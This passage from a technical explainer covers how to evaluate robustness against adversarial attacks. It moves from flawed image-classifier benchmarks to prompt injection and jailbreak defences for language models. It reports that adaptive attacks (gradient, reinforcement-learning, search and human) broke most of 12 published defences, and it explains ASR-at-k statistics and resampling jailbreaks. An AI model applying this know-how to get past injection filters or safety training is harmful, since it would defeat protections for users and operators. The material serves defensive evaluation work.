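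DEEPSEC rated a defence called NAT the best on CIFAR10 because it had the highest average score. Earlier work had found NAT less accurate than Mądry's adversarial training against the strongest attacks. The average also mixed threat models. About half of the tests used $L_\infty$ changes, 45% used $L_2$ and 5% used $L_0$, which counts how many pixels change. As Carlini points out, a score of 60% would measure performance against an attacker who chose a threat model at random in those proportions and then chose one of its attacks at random.

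The attacks were also too weak. DEEPSEC built them on undefended models and replayed them against the defended ones, which is a transfer test and usually a weak one. Ling and colleagues fairly warned readers that their evaluation was "non-adaptive", but they also called it "white-box", which would require attacks that use the defended model's own internals.

One comparison also used two different denominators, which made the weaker attack look better. An attack called LLC had a 39% success rate against a defended model, while its stronger, many-step version, ILLC, had 16.3%. LLC's rate covered only the 134 images on which it had already fooled the undefended model, while ILLC's covered all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

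Some of the code was faulty too. On the same model, the one-step attack from the panda example succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's version and 66% in Carlini's. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to make many of the published differences meaningless. He checked only four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found a serious flaw in each. He accepts that the results may have some value as evidence of how attacks transfer, which is probably the best use for them.

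### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, which removes many chances for error. It combines an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, a black-box attack called Square that uses only the model's scores, and the two kinds of APGD. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every submitted model with AutoAttack at the same budget. The 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported for CIFAR10 in 2024 is an AutoAttack score. Rankings change as people submit new models, so a quoted position needs a date.

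A standard attack makes scores easier to compare, but it can't adapt to each defence. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, APGD left the JPEG defence with at least 51% accuracy when the true figure was 1% or less. They didn't run all of AutoAttack, and its black-box attack, Square, might have exposed the problem. RobustBench flags a model if Square reduces its accuracy further than the gradient attacks do. This check can fail because a black-box attack may also miss the model's errors.

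AutoAttack scores are therefore most trustworthy for ordinary, adversarially trained networks that still have useful gradients. A defence that adds randomness, a detector or an unusual processing step also needs an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate the design of such attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. A later tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, automatically searches many combinations of attacks, settings and losses. According to Pintor's team, it finds somewhat lower accuracies than AutoAttack but takes much more computation.

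### When two versions of the same attack disagree

Naming an attack isn't enough to establish its strength, because software libraries implement the same attack differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five models for CIFAR10 and four for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 predictions and gradient calculations combined per image.

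They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. Let $U_a$ be the area under the model's robustness curve when implementation $a$ attacks it, and $U_*$ the area when every image gets the smallest successful change that any implementation found. If $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best combined result reaches zero accuracy, the score is

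$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-U_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-U_*}.$$

The score divides the accuracy that the implementation removed, added up over all budgets, by the most that all the implementations together removed. An implementation scores 100% if it matches the best known result on every image.

For $L_1$ changes on CIFAR10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on average over the models, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The main difference was that ART restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up its computing allowance before it could try smaller changes. The restarts might have done no harm without a limit on computation, so the gap partly reflects the benchmark's rules, but an evaluator with limited computing time would face the same problem.

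An attack's original code can perform worse than a later implementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% for $L_2$ changes and 39.1% for $L_\infty$, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions used different losses by default. Writing only "we used APGD" therefore leaves out details that could greatly change the result. A careful evaluator would report the library, its version, the loss, and the number of steps and restarts.

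No implementation reached 100% on average across the models, which is another reason to combine attacks input by input. Some failed outright, including one in the Foolbox library that succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR10 images for $L_1$ changes of unlimited size. Cinà and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a developer using a poor implementation could believe that a vulnerable system meets them. Running the attack on an undefended model first is an easy precaution, because an attack that cannot fool that model even with no limit on the size of the change is no use for testing a defended one.

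## Testing language-model defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence for a chat model or agent by running a fixed list of old attack prompts against it. The share of prompts that succeed is the static attack success rate (ASR), so called because nobody rewrites the prompts in response to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries a prompt, sees how the defended system responds, and rewrites the prompt. A defence can have a static ASR near zero and an adaptive ASR near 100%.

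### What a fixed list of prompts measures

Fixed lists of attacks give every team the same test and take little compute, while automated attacks on language models can take a lot. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build a short string to add to a request. GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

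The prompts on these lists worked against some earlier model, and developers have since had time to train newer models and defences on them or on similar prompts. A low static ASR could mean that a defence resists attacks in general, that it has learned to recognise this particular list, or that the underlying model already resisted the prompts without the defence. In *AutoDojo*, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would look excellent on that model.

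Some developers are open about this limit. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests its defence, which rewrites prompts before they reach the model, only against attackers who don't know the defence exists. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against static attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that failed, but the attack received no signal that would help it improve. The paper rightly doesn't count this as a success for its defence, because a better search might have worked. For the same reason, a stalled gradient attack is weak evidence that an image classifier is robust.

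### Why strong attacks are harder to find in text

Evaluators can test image classifiers with reliable attacks that need little compute, such as PGD. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators have no comparable attacks for language models, and that the security problems of language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers.

An attack on a classifier can maximise the model's error, but an attack meant to produce harmful output is harder to design because no formula defines "harmful". Researchers have instead maximised stand-ins, such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help. Even with a stand-in, the attacker must choose among separate tokens and can't adjust a word slightly in a useful direction, as one can with a pixel, so gradient searches are often little better than random ones.

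Attacks on language models usually have no perturbation budget, so the attacker has a wider range of inputs to search. For prompt injection, success is often easy to define, for example as whether the agent sent an email, but the attacker may not see the agent's intermediate steps and so may not know why an attempt failed.

Companies also update their models and filters without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test a month later. A fall in ASR might also come from a patch against the published attack.

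Rando and colleagues conclude that the strongest attacks, once found by automated search, now often come from human experts. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

### Twelve defences and their adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences in October 2025. The defences fall into four groups:

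- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to what the model reads (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO).
- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign).
- Filters use a separate model to flag suspicious text (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate (Data Sentinel and MELON).

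The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by trial and error), search guided by a language model, and attacks by people. For each defence, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. The search attack could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios from *AgentDojo*. For the human attacks, the team ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

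The original papers reported an ASR near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table shows some of the results. The low figures for Meta-SecAlign and Data Sentinel come from the original papers, and Nasr's team measured the other low figures with AgentDojo's static attacks. The PIGuard and MELON figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

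| Defence | Static or original result | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | ASR as low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Attacker got past it in every case |

The reinforcement-learning attack also reached an ASR of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ. Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker in some cases. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search attack had an ASR of 76% without this knowledge and 95% with it.

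Nasr and colleagues state that the attack success rates are not comparable across defences, because they mostly tested each defence the way its original paper did. A defence with a rate of 71% is not necessarily safer than one with 96% on another benchmark. They gave the attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything useful about the defence.

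The 12 defences also leave out an important kind. Some agents plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new action. The team skipped these because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, though they note that such designs suit only some tasks.

### Comparing each defence with no defence

A defence with a high adaptive ASR may still have helped, because the undefended model might have done worse. The search attack gives a fairer comparison because the team ran it on the same benchmark with and without each defence. In the table, Meta-SecAlign is the underlying model, and the last column gives benign utility.

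| Model and added defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, nothing added | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Meta-SecAlign, nothing added | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign with Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 68% |
| Meta-SecAlign with Model Armor | 4% | 82% | 58% |

The static test doesn't distinguish any of the defences from no defence on GPT-5 Mini. On Meta-SecAlign, Spotlighting has a lower static ASR than Model Armor but a much higher adaptive ASR, so a developer who relied on the static test would choose the weaker defence against adaptive attacks. That choice would also rest on very little evidence, because the static difference is only two or three scenarios.

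Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust. Their GPT-5 Mini results fit this conclusion poorly, since Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. The attack search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, so luck may explain part of the drop. The test is worth repeating before anyone dismisses Spotlighting or relies on it.

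### People against automated attackers

People and the search attack both tried the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario and the search had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search.

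The competition also produced much lower figures. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash protected by PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, and many other combinations of model and defence had rates below 5%. These rates are a poor measure of a defence because they count all submissions, including those from beginners and from people who sent the same thing repeatedly. Without PromptGuard, only 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the same model. Adding a filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the two challenges probably drew different people or different amounts of effort.

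Automated attackers have since improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models have an ASR below 1% on attacks from a large public competition. Because the attacks were replayed, this is a static score, even though people wrote them. The Google DeepMind team then used groups of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for injections. This attacker reliably succeeded against models that had previously looked robust, and every target was less resistant to more capable attacking models.

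The attacker's goals in that study were random, harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. This tests whether a model ignores instructions from untrusted text even when they look harmless. A model that follows such instructions might still refuse a harmful action, so the results don't show how often attackers could cause harm. The Gemini models also ran without the protections Google normally places around them.

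Other teams will struggle to check results like these because researchers mostly keep their strongest attackers private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, and it had a very low success rate even against older models. A developer who tests only with public tools may therefore report a low adaptive ASR that is nearly as uninformative as a static one.

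### What later tests found

In most 2026 tests, adaptive attacks did better than static ones, but not always by as much as in 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven of the same 12 defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The highest ASR for each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

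Even this gap may be partly due to the choice of cases. The team ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 that it had selected as vulnerable. The adaptive attacks still succeeded much less often than those of Nasr and colleagues, perhaps because the attackers were weaker or because small models more often fail to complete an attacker's task.

*PIArena* (2026) also reports higher ASRs for its adaptive attack against nearly all the defences it covers, and many defences that did well on one benchmark did badly on others. *AutoDojo*, however, which requires each new injection to differ from the ones it started with, sometimes has a lower ASR than the static attack, especially against weak defences. Evaluators should therefore combine the two kinds of attack case by case, as they do for images.

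Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest reply from developers of the tested defences, in *SecPO*. Two of them helped create StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and a third worked on both StruQ and the 2025 re-test. They accept that adaptive attacks succeed over 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, and they blame its training, which used weak, fixed attacks and a method that kept the model close to the original, undefended one.

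The new defence trains a model on injections that another model has repeatedly improved. Under the search attack from the 2025 re-test, with 800 attempts per task, its attack success rate on AgentDojo was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The defended model did about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of ordinary ability. These are the developers' own results, and an attacker who studies this particular defence may do better. But they suggest that the 2025 findings won't necessarily hold for later training-based defences.

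Defences outside the model may also resist adaptive attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine setups in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each answer before release let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to other tasks, because a program can search for a known secret much more easily than for harmful advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test rules that control an agent's actions from outside, but leaves open whether they resist strong adaptive attacks.

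### Whether a higher cost to the attacker counts as security

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by the strongest attacker, as computer security usually does. Even encryption is secure only because breaking it would take more computing power than any available computer has. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. They add that a real attacker can use kinds of attack that the developer did not anticipate.

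One objection to testing against the strongest attacker is that most attackers are weaker, so a defence that stops casual attempts still prevents real harm. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters limited but useful because they block unsophisticated attacks. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that the field is making progress because newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this may be true of the average attack, but that the worst case has barely improved and rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

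Much of this disagreement is about which attacker a developer faces and how much harm a single success would do. Attackers can also reuse what they find, so if one injection works on thousands of copies of an agent, the effort needed for the first success may not deter anyone. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" instead limits the severity of an attack by restricting what an agent can do.

Counting only successful attacks underestimates how many queries it takes to break a defence, especially a strong one. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries before the first success, but leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, this median is 73.5. The search failed in 53% of the scenarios, though, so the median over all of them is more than 800.

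*TRACE* (2026) includes the failures by dividing the average effort per goal, $\bar b$, by the success rate:

$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}.$$

It then divides the result for the defended model by the result for the undefended one. A score of 5 means each successful attack takes five times the resources with the defence in place.

This figure depends on when the attacker gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker achieves half of its goals after 20 queries each and never achieves the other half. If it gives up on a goal after 100 queries, it averages 60 queries per goal and 120 per success. If it gives up after 800, it averages 410 per goal and 820 per success. The defence is the same in both cases, so evaluators need to use the same stopping rule for every system they compare.

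*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, assuming the attacker drops weak candidates early. This is closer to what a developer wants to know about reuse, but the estimate depends on current prices and the pool of candidate attacks, and it could become outdated as attacking models improve.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead keeps a single score but gives less credit to successes that took more queries. A reader then can't tell whether a low score came from few successes or from ones that took many queries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes a good case for reporting such quantities separately.

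### Reporting the static score, the adaptive score and the effort

A developer should report three figures side by side, each with the same figure for the undefended model.

| Figure | What to state with it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Static ASR | The source of the prompts, and whether anyone trained or tuned the defence on them | A claim about known attacks that people copy without changing |
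| Adaptive ASR | The attacker's method, knowledge of the defence, feedback and query limit | A claim about attackers with similar skill and access; stronger ones may do better |
| Attacker's effort | Queries, money or working time, with failures included and the stopping rule given | A claim about which attackers the defence might deter |

Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, shows why all three are useful. The training lowered the static ASR from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive ASR only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before a success rose from 14 to 37. These medians leave out failures, but there were too few to affect them much. The training therefore blocked most copies of a known injection, but an attacker who can make 14 queries can probably make 37. Whether real attackers get that many tries depends on the product, and the number of tries can change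 an ASR as much as the choice of attack.

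## Stating how many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Language models pick their words partly at random, so even an unchanged prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Evaluators account for repeated attempts by reporting ASR at $k$, the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once in $k$ attempts.

### Why the one-shot rate can mislead

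Let $\theta_j$ be the chance that a single attempt at goal $j$ succeeds. If this chance stays fixed and the attempts are independent, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-\theta_j)^k$. Over $m$ goals, the expected ASR at $k$ is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-\theta_j)^k\big].$$

For a single attempt, the expected attack success rate is the average chance of success across the goals. For more attempts, it also depends on how those chances vary between goals. Suppose an attack on system A always works for 10% of the goals and never works for the rest, while on system B each attempt has a 2% chance of working for every goal.

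| Attempts at each goal | ASR on system A | ASR on system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |

A's ASR never changes, because extra attempts at a goal only repeat the first result. B's ASR passes A's at the sixth attempt. A developer who tests each goal once would conclude that B is much safer, and one who tests each goal 100 times would conclude the opposite.

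If attempts are independent, ASR at $k$ is at most $1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_1)^k$, which it reaches when every goal has the same chance of success. If the measured ASR at $k$ is well above this limit, the attempts probably weren't independent, for instance because the attacker learned from earlier failures.

This reversal assumes the attacker has one particular goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also considers an attacker who picks a goal at random for each attempt and accepts any success. Only the average chance of success matters to that attacker. After 20 attempts, they would have an 88% chance of at least one success against A and a 33% chance against B, so B is safer no matter how many attempts they make.

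### Estimating ASR at k from a limited test

The obvious way to measure ASR at 10 is to make ten attempts at each goal and count the goals achieved. A less noisy way is to make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is larger than $k$, and ask how often $k$ of them picked at random would include a success. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts succeeded, the answer is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if an attacker achieves a goal in three of 100 attempts, the estimated chance of achieving it at least once in ten attempts is 27%. Researchers who test code-writing models proposed this formula, but it can't give estimates for more attempts than were made. An evaluator who has made only 100 attempts has to extrapolate to estimate the chance of success within 1,000.

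Putting each goal's observed success rate, $c/n$, into the formula for ASR at $k$ makes goals with no observed successes look permanently safe, even though they may not be. If the true chance of success is 0.5% per attempt, the attacker has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. After those failures, the formula would predict no successes in 1,000 attempts, although the attacker would be over 99% likely to have at least one.

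Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, avoids this by estimating how the chances are distributed over all the goals. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the paper). The density at $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)},\qquad B(a,b)=\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt,$$

where $B(a,b)$ makes the total probability equal 1. A goal with chance $\theta$ survives $k$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. Averaging this over the distribution gives the share of goals that the attacker has still not achieved:

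$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_k=\int_0^1(1-\theta)^k\,\frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,d\theta=\frac{B(a,b+k)}{B(a,b)}.$$

The integral is easy because multiplying by $(1-\theta)^k$ only raises the power of $(1-\theta)$, which turns $b$ into $b+k$. The function $B$ can also be written as $\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The two copies of $\Gamma(a)$ cancel, leaving

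$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}.$$

When $k$ is large, adding $a$ to the argument of $\Gamma$ multiplies its value by about $k^a$. The last fraction is therefore close to $k^{-a}$, and

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k\approx 1-C\,k^{-a},\qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}.$$

The exponent $a$ sets how quickly the number of unachieved goals shrinks as the attacker makes more attempts. After $k$ attempts, the remaining goals are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt is below about $1/k$. Near zero, the share of goals with a chance below $t$ is proportional to $t^a$, which is why the remaining share shrinks as $k^{-a}$. A small $a$ means that many goals have a tiny chance of success, so extra attempts achieve little. With $a=1$, doubling the attempts halves the number of remaining goals. With $a=0.16$, halving it takes about 76 times as many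 attempts. Feng and colleagues say in one passage that a small exponent makes the risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the reverse.

To use the model, an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each goal and finds the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. A goal with no successes then counts as a goal with a low chance, not necessarily a zero chance. In the version that worked best, the evaluator starts from the measured ASR at $n$ and uses only $a$ to extrapolate:

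$$\mathrm{ASR}_k\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{a}.$$

If an attack has achieved 60% of its goals after 100 attempts, for instance, and $a$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They ran three attacks on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and scored the answers with two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true ASR at 1,000 attempts, then tried to predict that rate from a sample of 100 of those attempts.

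SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the shortcut. The abstract and results table give these figures, and the errors in the table average 1.66, so the 1.25 in the paper's introduction is probably left over from an earlier draft. The shortcut never overestimated the rate. Its worst prediction was 65%, when the true rate was 88% and SABER predicted 89%.

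In five of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 98%, which made it easier to predict. On the seven harder ones, SABER's average error was still only 2.3 points, compared with 17.2 for the shortcut. SABER's errors were usually underestimates, by as much as six points, so its predictions tend to make a system look slightly safer than it is.

The same experiments contain real reversals. In this table, the average chance per attempt is $a/(a+b)$, calculated from the fitted distribution, and the last column is measured. All three rows use HarmBench's own judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write strings that make a request more likely to succeed, and text augmentation randomly scrambles letters and capitalization.

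| Attack and model | Average chance per attempt | Exponent $a$ | ASR at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 0.16 | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 0.37 | 92.6% |
| Text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.81 | 97.6% |

Feng and colleagues point out that ADV-LLM does better than text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt, but that text augmentation has overtaken it by the fifteenth. ADV-LLM succeeds easily on some requests and almost never on others, while text augmentation has at least a small chance on most of them.

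Their figures also imply that, under text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B resists a single attempt better than GPT-4.1-mini, but attacks on it succeed for more of the requests after 1,000 attempts. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts. With the other judge, the models' success rates after 1,000 attempts are within a percentage point of each other, so the evidence that Llama is worse at that stage is weak. There is much stronger evidence that Llama loses its single-attempt advantage, because this happens with both judges.

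SABER can also work in reverse, predicting how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. Using 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three of the combinations would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95%. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are accurate enough to distinguish hundreds of attempts from tens of thousands.

When attempts are limited, testing more goals can help more than making more attempts at each one. In a simulation limited to 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of the exponent from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. An evaluator with a fixed list of 159 requests can only make more attempts at each request.

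### Where the model's assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that each goal's chance of success stays fixed and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions and may do much better than the curve predicts. A service that bans suspicious accounts also breaks them, but this lowers the attacker's chance of success. SABER's predictions therefore apply to an attacker who repeats the same automated procedure, and they shouldn't replace a test with an adaptive attacker.

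A Beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Some goals may be impossible, for example because a filter blocks a certain word every time. Feng and colleagues give an extension in which a share $\pi$ of the goals is never achieved, and the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. This share is hard to estimate because, after 100 failures, an impossible goal looks the same as one that is achieved once in 10,000 attempts.

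The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. SABER's predictions were still good in the two failed cases, but the true rates there were near 99%. Feng and colleagues used one collection of requests and two fairly old models, and left out the most expensive frontier models to save money. Like an ASR, the fitted exponent applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and goals.

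### A comparison of 392 responses with one

Published comparisons sometimes give one attack far more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who proposed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. It changes the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the prompt unchanged. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the gradient attack GCG.

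For GCG, they ran 500 steps on each request, took the final string and generated one response. For their own method, they tried 49 settings and generated eight responses with each, making 392 responses per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. The 0.89 for their method is therefore close to an ASR at 392, while the 0.31 for GCG is an ASR at 1.

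A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. The comparison therefore can't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, because the difference in attempts could account for the whole gap. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

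They also repeated the experiment on the same model with 100 harmful requests, generating 49 responses to each at every setting. ASR at 1 stayed near 20% at most settings. ASR at 49 rose steeply with temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice more random when raised. At higher temperatures, many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts. As with the invented systems A and B, the spread of the chances mattered more than their average.

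Plain resampling, which means sending the same unmodified request repeatedly, is a stronger attack than it sounds. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts each, but its baseline used only one response to each unmodified request. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts too, at a temperature of 2.0 on a small Llama 2 chat model, the attack success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on Llama 2, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

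The two studies used different judges, so their scores don't establish that most of these jailbreaks are worse than no jailbreak at all. A more lenient judge would raise the resampling score without any change in the model's behaviour, and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 attempts. High-temperature text is also often garbled, which may cause more errors in one judge than another. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to mostly agree, but they didn't score the same responses with both. Given that uncertainty, a gap of 0.05 is far too small to be conclusive.

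It is also unclear which model was used. According to the main text, there were 50 responses from the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, which Chu and colleagues had tested, but according to the appendix, there were 49 from the larger 13B version. These doubts don't undermine the practical advice that a new jailbreak should beat plain resampling with the same model, judge and number of attempts.

The names of these measures are little help in spotting such problems. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean the share of goals for which at least one of many attacks works, or the ASR of the single attack that works best across all goals. The first definition gives a higher number because a different attack can succeed on each goal. The ASR of the best single attack is also too high if the researchers chose that attack using the same goals they report results for, since its success on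 those goals will be partly due to luck.

### Reading the figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The security firm Gray Swan had tested the model with attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the ASR was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. Simon Willison copied the figures for two competitors from Anthropic's chart. The last two columns show the ceiling for independent attempts, calculated from each model's ASR at one attempt.

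| Model | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 100 | Ceiling at 10 | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

Claude's rate is only slightly below the ceiling at ten attempts but far below it at 100. All three of its figures fit a simple model in which 37% of the goals are never achieved and each of the others has a 7.5% chance of being achieved per attempt. This model gives an ASR of 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100. A single Beta distribution that matches the first two figures would predict about 85% at 100.

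Other patterns could also fit these results, but they would give different ASRs beyond 100 attempts. The ASR would still be 63% after 1,000 attempts if the other 37% of goals can never be achieved, but it would keep rising if they are merely difficult. Measuring the ASR at 1,000 attempts would help to settle which is true. All of these are static ASRs, and Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to exceed them.

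The number of attempts also changes how large Claude's advantage looks. Gemini's ASR is 2.7 times Claude's at one attempt and only 1.5 times at 100, but the gap between them widens from 8 to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.1 and Gemini are practically tied at one attempt and four points apart at 100, though a four-point difference is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the test.

Press accounts differ on what Gray Swan attacked. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* labels the 4.7% as a coding result. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports a 63% success rate when attackers used 100 attacks. At 4.7% per attempt, about five of those 100 attacks would work on average, but a reader could take the 63% to mean that 63 of them did.

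Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, is the better guide. It presents Gray Swan's benchmark as a test of agents that use tools, in which attackers try to make them do things such as leak confidential data or make unauthorised payments. One chart covers only injections hidden in outside material, and another adds jailbreaks and injections typed directly to the model. The Decoder calls them all prompt injections, so anyone quoting the series should check which chart it matches.

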